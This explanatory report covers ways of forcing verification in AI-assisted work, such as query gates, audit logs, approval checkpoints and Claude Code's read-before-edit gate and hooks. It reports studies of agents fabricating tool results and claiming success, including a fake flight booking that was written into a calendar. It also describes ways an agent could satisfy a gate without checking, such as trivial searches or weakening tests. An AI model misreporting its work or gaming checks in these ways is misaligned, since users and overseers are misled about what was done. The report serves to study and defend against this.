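# Making verification happen in AI-assisted work: required source queries, audit trails and human checkpoints compared

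## What it takes for a check to occur and not merely be claimed

Verifying a piece of work means comparing it with the source it should agree with. AI systems add a difficulty, because the system that produces the work can also state, with no extra effort, that somebody checked it. Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to update a supplier's bank details from an email. The assistant changes the account number in the payments system and adds the note "verified against the register", but no person or program opened the register. The new number may still be right. But the accounts clerk who reads the note now has less reason to open the register herself, so the false note probably does more harm than an empty field would.

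Software companies, courts, regulators and hospitals all face some version of this problem, and each has built procedures meant to make a check happen, or at least to show when it hasn't.

### Why the note costs nothing

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a tool, an ordinary program such as a database search or a file editor. A tool call is the model's request to run one, written as a short structured block containing the tool's name and inputs. *How tool use works*, developer documentation from Claude's maker Anthropic, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The surrounding application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. The loop normally ends when the model answers without requesting a tool.

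An agent is an AI model that acts in such a loop. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes it as managing the data retrieval, executing the tool and feeding the result back. A harness can also enforce rules that the model cannot skip.

Inside the harness, a search of the register is a structured request followed by a result. A statement that the search took place is only text in the final message, and the model can produce it whether or not it made any request. The clerk in the example sees only that message. Anthropic's engineers make the same distinction in their vocabulary for testing agents. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

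### Reviewing and verifying

She could still review the change and let it through because the account number has the right number of digits, the bank exists and the supplier's name has the usual spelling. But this only checks whether the output looks right, and a fraudster's account number would also have the right number of digits. To verify the change, she has to compare the account number with the source.

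The compliance writer Rochia (2026) argues in *Don't Trust. Verify* that rules requiring a "human in the loop" mostly demand review and rarely demand verification. The gap is easy to miss when output is fluent and well organised, because a reviewer under time pressure ends up judging whether it sounds plausible. Rochia uses a broader notion of verification than the one here, in which an institution examines the inputs, assumptions and alternatives behind an analysis and can reconstruct the path to its conclusion. For most of the cases that follow, it is demanding enough to ask whether the output matches its source, and that question has a yes-or-no answer. The auditor Hom (2026) describes the everyday form of this check in *AI Output*. Because AI can invent sources, or cite real ones for things they do not contain, she asks for the sources and opens them herself.

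The narrow definition does have a cost. A register entry can be out of date, and an output that matches a wrong source passes.

### Forcing functions

Hom's habit works because she keeps it up. A company that doesn't want to depend on habits could have its payments system reject any new account number until a register search for that supplier has run. This is a forcing function, a design that makes the next step impossible until someone or something has taken a required action. The usual reference for this design term is Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things*, which describes situations in which failure at one stage prevents the next. His first example is a car that will not start without its key. Norman sorts forcing functions into three kinds, taken from safety engineering.

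- An interlock forces operations into the proper order. A microwave oven cuts its power the instant the door opens, and an automatic car stays in Park until the driver presses the brake. The register rule is an interlock as well: search first, save afterwards.
- A lock-in keeps an operation going and prevents someone from ending it too early, like the prompt that appears when a person tries to close a program without saving. Anthropic's guide to hooks (commands that its coding tool, Claude Code, runs at fixed points in a session) contains a counterpart for agents. When the agent tries to stop, the hook has a Claude model judge whether all the requested tasks are complete, and if they are not, the agent has to go on working.
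- A lockout keeps people away from a danger or prevents an event. Norman's example is the gate on a stairway at ground level, which stops people fleeing a fire from running on down into the basement. The hooks guide has a script that blocks every edit to a list of protected files.

*A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, by Wan and Bolton, explains where to place a block. When someone skips a step, there is no action to block, but another step then follows too early, and the designer can block that one. This method fails when people skip the last step of a task, because no step comes after it. The paper's remedy is to reorder the task so that it reaches its main goal only at the very end. In the case of the supplier's bank details, the register search must therefore come before the save. A rule that asks for the search afterwards forces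 nothing, because the new number is already in place.

Wan and Bolton also rank the three kinds by how much freedom they remove, from the interlock (most) to the lockout (least), and advise designers to pick the least restrictive one that prevents the error. They worry that strict constraints make a system less resilient, because people often rescue a system by doing something its designers did not foresee, and a strict constraint blocks that action as well as the mistake. If the register goes offline on the day the company pays its suppliers, the interlock also stops the clerk from correcting an account number she knows is wrong.

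Forcing functions differ from reminders, policies and instructions in a prompt, although people often use these for the same purpose. Staff can dismiss a box reading "Have you checked the register?" with one click, and a policy that they must check doesn't stop them from saving without doing so. Wan and Bolton also apply the term to warnings, training and laws, which they call "soft" forcing functions, but this report uses Norman's stricter sense. The *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* from AHRQ, the US government agency for healthcare quality, lists interlocks and forcing functions among its stronger remedies after a medical accident, checklists among the intermediate ones, and warnings, new policies and training among the weaker. This order is a recommendation and comes with no measurements.

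An instruction in a prompt ("always search the register before you save") is one more piece of text that the model takes into account, even though it looks more like a command to a machine than a policy does. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says the model will follow such a rule "most of the time" but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted text meant to redirect it. For something that must never happen, the post calls an instruction "the wrong tool" and recommends hooks and permissions, which the harness applies regardless of what the model writes.

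Checks enforced by code can also fail. A Claude Code hook blocks an action by returning exit code 2 when its script ends. According to Anthropic's guide, if the script breaks and returns a different error code, the action still goes ahead on most events, unless the hook's settings make a failure block it. Whoever installs a hook therefore has to plan for its failure in advance.

People also bypass gates that work. Some train and machine operators tied down the "dead man's switch", a control that they had to keep pressed for the machine to run, or put a heavy weight on the pedal. Designers responded with switches that require moderate pressure, repeated presses or answers to questions. According to Norman, people disable forcing functions because they are a nuisance in normal use, so the designer has to keep the nuisance small. From here on, "workaround" means a way of satisfying a gate's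 formal condition without doing the check it was meant to compel. One example is an agent searching the register for the letter "a" and then saving the new account number.

### What a gate, a record and an approval can each establish

The designs in the coming cases fall into three families, and they supply different kinds of evidence.

A query gate is a software rule that blocks an update or an answer until the relevant source has been queried. The payments system's register rule is one. The gate can establish that somebody or something consulted the source, but not that anyone compared the two account numbers. A simple gate would open even if the search returned a different number or no company at all. A company could build a stricter gate that verifies the update itself, by comparing its account number with the one in the register and rejecting a mismatch. But this works only when both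 sides are exact data, so it can't check a summary of a contract or a claim about what a court held.

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of what was done, by whom or what, and on which input. It doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it can establish that an event took place and, if the record is complete, that an event did not. In the example, the harness's log for that afternoon would show that the agent read an email and then wrote to the payments system without searching the register in between, so anyone who opened the log would see that the note was false. For this to work, someone has to open the log, ideally before the company pays the invoice. The log also has to come from the harness, because an agent's own account of its steps could be false in the same way as the note. A tool receipt, which is a signed record the harness makes of one tool call, is a stricter way to meet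 this second condition.

A human checkpoint is a point where work stops until a named person approves, rejects or corrects it. It is also a forcing function, but it forces a decision, which a person can make without examining the work. Approval can establish that someone accepted responsibility, but Rochia objects that it leaves open whether the analysis would survive scrutiny. Checkpoints typically fail through overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output, or through approval fatigue, which is the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many mostly harmless items. Coding agents that ask permission for one command after another are an obvious place to look for approval fatigue.

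None of the three designs shows by itself that the result is correct. Suppose two suppliers have nearly the same name and the agent searches for the wrong one. The gate lets the agent proceed because a search ran, and the log records that search accurately. The manager sees a register entry next to a matching account number and approves the payment, which goes to the wrong company even though all three designs worked.

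### A formula for escaped errors

It helps to separate two quantities that the word "checked" runs together. The occurrence rate, o, is the share of cases in which the verification step takes place at all. The catch rate, c, is the share of errors found when the step does take place. With p for the share of outputs that contain an error to begin with,

share of outputs with an escaped error = p × (1 − o × c)

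The formula is this reference's own way of accounting for errors and does not come from the literature. In it, o × c is the share of errors that the check stops.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 changes to bank details are wrong (p = 10%). Staff check half of all changes (o = 50%) and catch 80% of the errors in those they check (c = 80%). They therefore check 50 of the wrong changes, catch 40, and let 60 through, which is 6% of all changes. If the company then installs a gate that forces a check on every change, and the quality of checking holds, staff catch 80 of the 100 errors and let 20 through, which is 2% of all changes.

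The catch rate may not hold, because staff now have twice as many checks to do, most of them on changes that are fine. If the checks become perfunctory and the catch rate drops to 20%, staff catch only 20 errors and 8% of changes go out wrong, which is worse than before the gate. The break-even point here is a catch rate of 40%, where the forced check stops as many errors as the voluntary one did. More generally, forcing a check reduces escaped errors only if it raises o × c.

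The same calculation covers the false note. If clerks at the company without a gate check only one change in ten when they read "verified against the register", o is 10%, and 9.2% of changes go out wrong instead of 6%.

The formula assumes that staff fix every error they find and introduce no new ones. It also holds p fixed, although people may take less care over a draft when they know that a compulsory check comes later. Perhaps most importantly, it treats voluntary checks as random, when what matters is how often they occur on outputs that contain errors. Experienced staff probably check the changes that look odd. If the clerks in the first scenario examine half of all changes but 80% of the wrong ones, only 3.6% of changes go out wrong, and a gate that lowers this to 2% helps much less than the formula suggests.

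The occurrence rate is also easier to measure than the catch rate, because it only requires counting the checks in a complete log. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so someone has to plant errors or wait for real ones to be discovered.

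## Agents that report results from tools they never ran

A harness that logs every tool call can count how often an agent reports a tool's result without calling the tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, did this for 13 agents and found rates between 0% and 42.5%. The figures here come from the latest version of the preprint, which withdraws several conclusions from the first two versions.

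### Checking the trace instead of the answer

Gurram re-scored 33,583 traces, each the stored record of one agent working on one task. The agents used simulated tools to look up forecasts, create and delete calendar events, check pairs of drugs for interactions and order products. Most of these tools compute their output from the inputs alone, so the same call always returns the same result. Gurram could therefore check the log by rerunning calls, and all 10,396 reruns matched it.

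The scoring instrument is a validator, an ordinary program with no AI model in it. It accepts a trace only if the trace passes four tests:

- Tools: every call that the task required actually ran.
- Parameters: the calls ran with the right inputs, such as the city and date in the question.
- State: if the task was to change something, the agent made exactly the changes the user asked for.
- Answer: the final answer contains every required value, and each temperature, price or date in it comes from the correct tool result or from the question.

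The validator works out the required calls from the question rather than from the benchmark's answer key. Gurram found that the key contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, for instance by naming a different product.

Applying all four tests requires a full log. For the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, only the final answers and step counts remain, so the validator could apply only the last test to them.

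### How often agents invented a result

An agent fabricates tool use when it obtains no tool output but still asserts something that only a tool could have supplied, such as a temperature or a successful deletion. Gurram wrote a simple rule to detect this, excluding refusals, empty answers and statements of intent, and also had an AI model judge the traces that contained no tool call. The table gives the results of both methods for eight of the 13 agents.

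| Model | Traces | Called a tool | Fabricated (rule) | Fabricated (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86% | 10.5% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 61% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |

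The rule's percentages are lower bounds. The AI judge also flagged 96% of the traces that the rule flagged, but the rule flagged only about two thirds of those the judge flagged. Gurram calls the judge's figures provisional because nobody has yet compared them with human labels. The zero for GPT-4o comes from 50 traces, so the true rate could be as high as 7%.

These traces come from an experiment in which the harness tampered with the agent's first tool call. The tampering can't explain the missing calls, because it starts only once the harness has a call to run. In runs without tampering, the validator still classed 51% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's traces and 8.2% of DeepSeek-V3's as fabricated.

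### The parser fault

Model providers offer an interface for tools, native function calling, in which tool calls arrive separately from the text. Gurram's harness instead used a text-only version of an older method, ReAct. The model is prompted to write a line that begins with "Action:" and names a tool and its inputs. The harness finds this line and runs the tool, and this repeats until the model writes a line that begins with "Final Answer:".

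Suppose the task is to report the temperature in Mumbai. The fault then works like this:

1. The model writes an action line that requests the weather for Mumbai.
2. Nothing makes it stop there. A harness can set a stop sequence, a string at which the model's output ends, but this one had none. The model carries on and writes a final answer with a plausible temperature.
3. The parser, the part of the harness that reads the output, gives priority to a final answer. It finds one and ends the episode.
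4. The action never runs. The user receives a temperature, and the log contains no tool result.

Among the proprietary models, no tool ran in 469 traces of this experiment, and in 462 of these the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. So in nearly every case the model had requested a tool, and the harness dropped the request. (Not all 469 are fabrications. The AI judge's labels add up to 272, and the other answers, on its reading, claimed no tool result.)

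The choice of model still matters a great deal, but the interface can matter about as much. With the same parser, GPT-4.1-nano called a tool in 99% of its traces and Qwen2.5-14B in 61%. With native function calling, Qwen2.5-14B's rate rose to 93.5%. If the required check is a source lookup, the same model performed it about 50% more often after the interface changed. A company that measured 61% and concluded that it needed a better model would have overlooked the effect of the interface.

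Gurram suggests three repairs: native function calling, a stop sequence after the action, or a harness that rejects any final answer if the action before it has not run. The last is a query gate that adds very little overhead. Gurram expects these changes to remove much of the fabrication but has not measured how much. Signed receipts are another remedy and expose a missing call afterwards.

### What graders accept

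Most evaluations of agents compare the final answer with a reference text, but this benchmark's references only describe the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Earlier versions of the study accepted an answer if it contained one of the first few longer words of the reference, so an answer that mentioned Mumbai passed whatever temperature it gave.

Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of its 306 undisturbed traces. On those traces, it scored 63.4% by text matching but only 5.6% by the validator. It ranks above o3-mini by text matching, although o3-mini has the highest validator score, 77.1% (on only 35 traces).

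Human graders wrongly accepted the same answers. Three annotators marked 100 traces as correct or incorrect, using the same descriptive references, and were unanimous on 91. The validator could score 85 of the traces and disagreed with the majority of annotators on 18. One adjudicator compared these 18 with the real tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two cases were unclear.

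In eight of the 18 cases, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result, and the annotators accepted it. Those eight made up a quarter of the 32 answers they accepted, out of 85 in total. In four other cases, they wrongly rejected the agent's answer. For example, the reference assumed a booking, so they marked an agent wrong for refusing to book an occupied slot.

Gurram developed the validator while looking at some of the same data, so its finer judgements call for caution. This matters less for the eight cases, because the log records whether a tool ran. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, but agreement proves little when no reviewer has the source.

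A tool call can run and still return the wrong data. In the tampering experiment, the harness replaced one input of the first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, and Gurram compared each run with an undisturbed run of the same task. Over 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, it rose from 26.3% to 71%, and the agents rarely detected the wrong value and repeated the call. A simple query gate would have let all of these altered calls through. When a panel of three AI judges compared answers with the descriptive references, the measured increase over the same 1,085 pairs was only 2.5 points.

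### A monitor that did no better than chance

Gurram also tested a program that withholds an agent's answer if the agent's tool calls have failed twice, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The program needs no AI model and takes about seven millionths of a second per trace. In an earlier version of the preprint, Gurram reported that the program reduced hallucination in every model that called tools, but he withdrew that claim in the latest version.

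Withholding answers reduces the number of wrong ones that reach the user, even when the answers are chosen at random. A useful monitor therefore has to do better than withholding the same share of answers at random. With GPT-4o-mini and text-match scoring, the monitor withheld a third of 600 answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random withholding would have reduced it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor's ability to pick out wrong answers.

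This small advantage disappeared under the validator. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of the 475 tasks that the validator could score. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong and 86 right, whereas a random choice of 186 tasks would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. In total, the agent gave 144 correct answers without the monitor and 41 with it. Some of this gap is noise, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of labels, but the result gives no evidence that the monitor can pick out wrong answers.

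Part of the explanation is that the number rule reacts to list numbering and fragments of dates. The rule about failed calls responds mostly to a defect in the harness, whose prompt did not show the model which inputs each tool expects. Once Gurram added that information, malformed calls became rare and there was little left for the rule to detect. The monitor also cannot detect fabricated tool use when no call ran, because it has no tool result to compare the answer with.

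The formula for escaped errors would capture none of this because it counts only the errors that get through. A monitor that withheld every answer would get a perfect score.

### A flight booking that the agent never confirmed

Agents also skip checking whether their own actions worked. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from joint tests by the AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea. The agent had to book a flight through a web browser and enter it in a calendar.

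The agent reached the payment page and clicked "Pay". The browser tool's reply included a suggestion to take a snapshot, which would have shown the updated page. The agent only waited, then claimed to see the message "Payment has been completed". No tool output contained that message, and a later snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, took no snapshot, and claimed to see the reservation details. It then created two real events in Google Calendar with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

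The calendar entries make this worse than a false sentence in a chat. A traveller who doubts the agent and checks the calendar will find entries that match the agent's claim, because the agent wrote them. A gate could have prevented the entries by blocking the calendar until a snapshot showed a confirmation page.

Baek and colleagues saw other claims of this kind but do not report how often they occurred. One agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, although it had noted two steps earlier that it could not attach the file. The test setting itself may also cause some cases. When the booking site did not open in another run of the flight task, the agent reasoned that it was in a demo environment and invented reservation details for the calendar.

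### Measurements on newer models

Gurram's study has one author and one harness, and its models are now old. Its use of simulated tools is probably a less serious limitation. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, the agents gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by eight more recent models. Each agent worked on a simulated database, whose final state shows whether the agent did what the customer asked. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of these (6% of all conversations) the agent's last message claimed success. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking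 reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to conclude without checking that the action must have worked.

The rate also varied by setting, from close to half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks to 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This would fit the idea that an agent makes fewer false claims when someone else can check, but Advani warns that only one setting allowed such checks, and it had just 15 false claims.

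AI judges that read the conversations were poor at telling false successes from real ones. The best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Unlike Gurram's monitor, the classifier clearly beats chance, but it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work.

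The judge in the Singapore and Korea tests did better and caught the missing handbook. It answered narrow questions written for each task and could see the tool call that sent the email. Human reviewers agreed with it on 95.6% of criteria in one institute's runs and 99.3% in the other's, although many of those criteria were presumably easy.

The newest models seem less likely to invent results when they lack the tool a task requires. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card (the developer's own test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave its models prompts that required a tool they did not have. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8% of cases, against 26% for Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The older models often wrote out fake tool calls with fake results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half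 as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, but this category is much broader than false claims of completion. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test by Harsh Soni that scores skipped tools and invented outputs separately, found that the best of 19 models used its tools cleanly 86.33% of the time.

A tool can also run and return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to make a tool call and then gave it a broken result. When the result carried an error status, the model never invented an answer or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing or damaged, the model invented one or the other in up to 45.3% of cases, depending on the type of damage. The average over all types, including the two with an error status, was 14.1%.

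The researchers then added an instruction to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and the average fell to 0.87%. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Failure-Transparent Agents* across six models and 3,600 human-labelled responses. False claims of success fell from 22.8% to 9.3% with a general instruction to be transparent, and to 0.8% with a structured format for the evidence.

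These are large effects for instructions in a prompt. But in the experiments by Sethi and colleagues, the model fabricated in nearly half of the responses where it left out the status line. A harness could reject any answer without the line, with almost no overhead.

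## A coding tool that must read a file before changing it

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a built-in query gate. Its harness can block a change to a file that the agent hasn't read. Until July 2026, the gate covered every edit by every model. Anthropic then relaxed it, and for newer models the harness now often accepts an exact quotation from the file instead of a read. The two versions establish different things, which matters to anyone who wants a similar gate for supplier records or contracts.

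The gate exists because a colleague, another agent or a formatter (a program that tidies code layout) may have changed a file since the agent last read it. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an unofficial account from before the change, describes how a model sometimes relies on file contents from earlier in the conversation and edits the file without rereading it.

### What counts as having read the file

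Claude Code's Edit tool replaces one piece of text with another. The agent supplies the old text and the new text, and the harness makes the replacement. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, as it stood in October 2026, an edit has to pass three checks:

- Read: the agent has read the file in the current conversation. If a file is too long, the agent gets the first page and a notice that the view is partial, and this doesn't count.
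- Match: the old text appears in the file exactly as written. One wrong space is enough to fail.
- Uniqueness: the old text appears only once, unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence.

An agent can also pass the first check by viewing the file with certain shell commands, provided that the command covers a single file and doesn't pass its output to another program. Anthropic (2026) dates the first accepted commands, `cat` and `sed -n`, to 1 April in its changelog, and *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) adds `grep`. This makes the check weaker than it sounds. A `grep` for the word "fee" prints only the lines that contain it, and `head` prints only the first few lines, but both count as reads, even though viewing the first page of a long file doesn't count.

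The main exception depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must always read a file before editing it. Newer models can edit an unread file if the Read tool is available and reading the file would not require a permission prompt. One reason for these conditions may be that a successful edit reveals that the file contains the text being replaced, so an agent could otherwise test guesses about a file it has no permission to open.

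Before version 2.1.208, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) dates to 13 July, the harness refused any edit to a file that had changed since the agent read it. It now applies the edit if the old text matches the current content exactly and unambiguously, again provided it can read the file without a prompt. The result includes a note that the file has other changes, so that the agent rereads it before any edit that depends on the surrounding text. In all other cases, the agent must reread the file before editing it.

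The Write tool replaces a whole file. Since version 2.1.228, newer models can use it to overwrite an existing file they have never read, under the same two conditions. Write involves no old text, so in this case the harness can check neither a prior read nor a quotation. Jupyter notebooks still need the read on every model, and so do files that the agent has seen only in part. Requiring a read for partly seen files but not for unseen ones makes some sense, because a model that has seen only the first page may treat it as the whole file and drop the rest.

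### The strict gate, step by step

The version from before July is the easier one to copy. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, it works roughly like this:

1. When the agent reads a file, the harness stores the content and a timestamp under the file's path.
2. When the agent requests an edit, the harness looks up the path.
3. If it finds no entry, or an entry for only part of the file, it refuses and tells the agent to read the file.
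4. If the file's modification time is later than the timestamp, the harness compares the current content with the stored content. It refuses if they differ.
5. The harness looks for the old text in the file.
6. If the edit needs a person's approval, the harness shows the change and waits.
7. After the approval, the harness repeats the comparison from step 4 and writes the file immediately.

Step 4 compares the file's content as well as its modification time because cloud storage and antivirus programs often update the time without changing the content. A gate that checked only the time would block many harmless edits.

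Suppose a file contains the line `fee = total*0.02`, and a user asks the agent to raise the fee from 2% to 3%. The agent reads the file at 10:00. At 10:01 a formatter adds spaces, so the line becomes `fee = total * 0.02`. At 10:02 the agent asks the harness to replace `fee = total*0.02`. The strict gate rejects the edit because the file's modification time and content have changed. The agent reads the file again and quotes the line with its spaces, and the edit succeeds. The agent would also have to reread the file under the current rule, because the old text no longer matches.

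The two rules differ if the formatter doesn't change this line and only reorders some lines at the top. The strict gate still rejects the edit, while the relaxed one applies it and reports the other changes, which avoids a failed edit and a second read. But if a colleague has meanwhile added `fee = fee * 1.5` just below, to reach the same 3%, the agent's edit brings the fee to 4.5%. The strict gate would have made the agent reread the file, including the colleague's line, before editing, while the relaxed one reports other changes only after the edit.

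Since 1 April 2026, Claude Code's shell tool has also warned the agent when a formatter command modifies files it has already read. The warning doesn't cover changes a colleague makes in their own editor.

### Why the comparison comes at the moment of writing

A person may take several minutes to approve an edit in step 6. If the harness compared the file only before asking, it could miss a change made during the wait and overwrite it, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The second comparison, made after approval, guards against this. The first spares the person from reviewing an edit that is bound to fail. According to a code comment quoted in the unofficial account, developers should not add any operation between the second comparison and the write that would let other tasks run.

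This makes the gap very short but probably doesn't close it, since another program can still write to the file in that instant. A database can close it by comparing and writing in a single operation. The instruction is then "save this account number only if the record is still at version 7". If somebody else has changed the record, it is at version 8, so the database doesn't save the number and the agent has to read the record again.

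### The same gate for records and documents

In Claude Code, the agent reads the same file it changes. With the supplier's bank details, the agent changes a record in the payments system, but the source is the register. A version number on the payments record can show that nobody has changed that record since the agent read it, but it provides no information about the register. A company that wants a check against the source has to ask for evidence from the source itself.

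- A query identifier: every register search returns a one-off number, and the payments system accepts an update only with such a number. The software looks up the search behind it and checks that it concerned this supplier and ran within, say, the last ten minutes. This proves that a recent search for the named supplier took place. If the software doesn't check the supplier, a number from any search will do.
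- A version number: the update names the version of the register entry it relies on, and the software compares this with the current version. A match proves that the entry hasn't changed since that version. It doesn't prove that the agent looked at the account number, because the version might also appear in a list of search results.
- An exact quotation: the agent submits a passage from the source, and the software searches the source for it. A match proves that the passage is there at that moment. This also works for contracts and reports, where the software can't simply compare two values. But it can't tell whether the passage supports the claim. "The supplier may end the contract with 30 days' notice" could match perfectly although the next sentence excludes the first year.

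A shorter quotation is weaker evidence that anyone read the source, because it is easier to guess. An agent that has never opened a settings file might correctly guess that it contains `DEBUG = True`, and for a newer model the edit would then succeed. A longer quotation requires the model to write more text and makes a wrong character more likely. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic switched the Edit tool to shorter quotations to save tokens, the units in which providers measure and bill a model's output. This makes sense for editing, where the quotation only has to identify one place in the file.

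Software can also be too strict about quotations. The unofficial account describes repairs that Claude Code makes before it compares the quotation with the file, such as removing line numbers the model copied with the text or treating curly and straight quotation marks as the same. A gate for scanned contracts would need many more repairs, and each one makes a false match slightly more likely.

A company could build the register rule in Claude Code with two hooks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a PostToolUse hook, which runs after a tool call succeeds, and a PreToolUse hook, which runs before a call and can block it. After each successful register search, the PostToolUse hook would save the supplier, the account number and the time. Before each change to the payments system, the PreToolUse hook would look for a matching entry and, if it found none, return "deny" with a reason, which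 the harness shows to the model. It could also compare the saved account number with the one in the proposed change. The saved entries need to be somewhere the agent can't write, or it could add the missing one itself.

### Forcing a tool call

A developer can also require the query itself instead of blocking an update. The interfaces developers use to access models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, have a setting called tool choice. By default, the model decides whether to call a tool, but the developer can require its next output to include a tool call, either to a tool the model picks or to one the developer names.

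Forced tool choice guarantees little more than a request. The harness still has to run it, which Gurram's harness often failed to do. The model still chooses the inputs, so a forced register search can be a search for the letter "a". The developer also has to lift the requirement after the lookup, because a model that must call a tool every time can never give a final answer. Forced tool choice therefore suits tasks where the developer knows in advance which lookup is needed and when. It doesn't make an agent consult a second source that it turns out to need halfway through, whereas a gate on the update applies whenever the agent attempts the update.

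### Refusing "done" until the tests have run

Wan and Bolton's problem with the last step of a task also applies to coding agents. If the agent skips the tests and finishes, there is no later step to block. Claude Code addresses this by treating the end of a response as an event, called Stop, to which a user can attach a hook.

The site claudefa.st publishes a script for this. When the agent tries to stop, the script runs the project's tests and, if they fail, returns "block" with the instruction to fix them. To prevent an endless loop, the script lets the agent stop without running the tests if a Stop hook has already sent it back to work. The agent can therefore stop on its second attempt with tests still failing, although the site claims that Claude now "cannot stop responding until tests pass".

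The script also gives the tests 60 seconds. If they take longer, Python raises an error that the script doesn't handle, and the script crashes without blocking anything. In a project with slow tests, the check would never stop the agent from finishing. A better script would treat a timeout as a failure and allow a fixed number of attempts. After that, it would let the agent stop but show the user that the tests still fail.

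Anthropic later made one kind of hook safer. Since 3 November 2026, developers who build their own agents with its software kit have been able to set a hook function to block the action if the function itself fails.

Claude Code has another event that fires when the agent marks an item on its task list as completed. A company that uses a hook on this event to require passing tests could lose that check by upgrading to a newer model. Anthropic now leaves the task-list tools out by default for its newer models, which keep track of their work without a written list, so the hook would presumably never run.

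### Ways through the gate

An agent can satisfy the completion hook by weakening the tests. The script runs `npm test`, which runs whatever test command the project's settings file defines, and the agent can usually edit that file. It could also delete the failing test or change the expected value. A hook can protect the test files, but if it checks only the editing tools, it won't stop a shell command from rewriting them. Running the tests from a copy that the agent can't reach is safer.

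A query can also run and return a false result. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's text search returned "No files found" when it rejected a search pattern as invalid, even if the text was in the files. Before version 2.1.212, an error message from an overloaded server could reach the model as if it were web page content. A gate that checks only whether a query ran would have let the model proceed in both cases.

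Some tools return an account of a source instead of the source itself. For most web pages, Claude Code uses a separate model call to extract what the agent asked for. Anthropic warns that a result saying that a page doesn't mention something "may only mean the prompt didn't ask about it". An agent also gets only an account when it delegates a check to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. The first agent receives the subagent's closing text, but not the tool calls behind it.

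A gate that accepts any fetch from the last ten minutes could also let through data that is 25 minutes old, because the web tool stores each response for 15 minutes by default. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a limit of 200 web searches per interactive session to stop runaway loops. Once a session reaches the limit, a search does nothing and the agent gets a notice to continue with what it has. A gate that only counted calls would still accept that search.

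In March 2026 Anthropic began to save tokens by having the tool answer a second read of an unchanged file with a short note that nothing had changed, instead of the file's content. It removed the note on 3 November, and the tool now returns the content again. Anthropic gave no reason in the changelog, but in a long session the harness may have replaced the earlier text with a summary, in which case the note is accurate but of little use to the model.

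When the tool refuses an edit, the model doesn't always read the file again. It may resend the same edit, and each attempt fails for the same reason and uses another model call. The harness can limit the number of attempts or include the file's current content in the refusal.

Even after a proper read, the harness can't see whether the text influenced the edit. Quotation matching covers this for the quoted lines only.

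### Costs and effect

In the simplest case, the gate adds one call: a read before an edit that might have been enough alone. If the file changes between the read and the edit, the strict version needs four calls: the read, the refused edit, the second read and the final edit. Each read also adds the file's text to the model's input. Keeping the record takes memory. According to Anthropic, Claude Code held up to 1,000 full files for this purpose until a July 2026 release capped the store at 16 MB.

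Anthropic's description of the rule doesn't include how often the harness refuses an edit or how much time this adds. A company that wants to count refusals itself would have to use the session transcripts, because requests that fail a tool's own validation never reach hooks.

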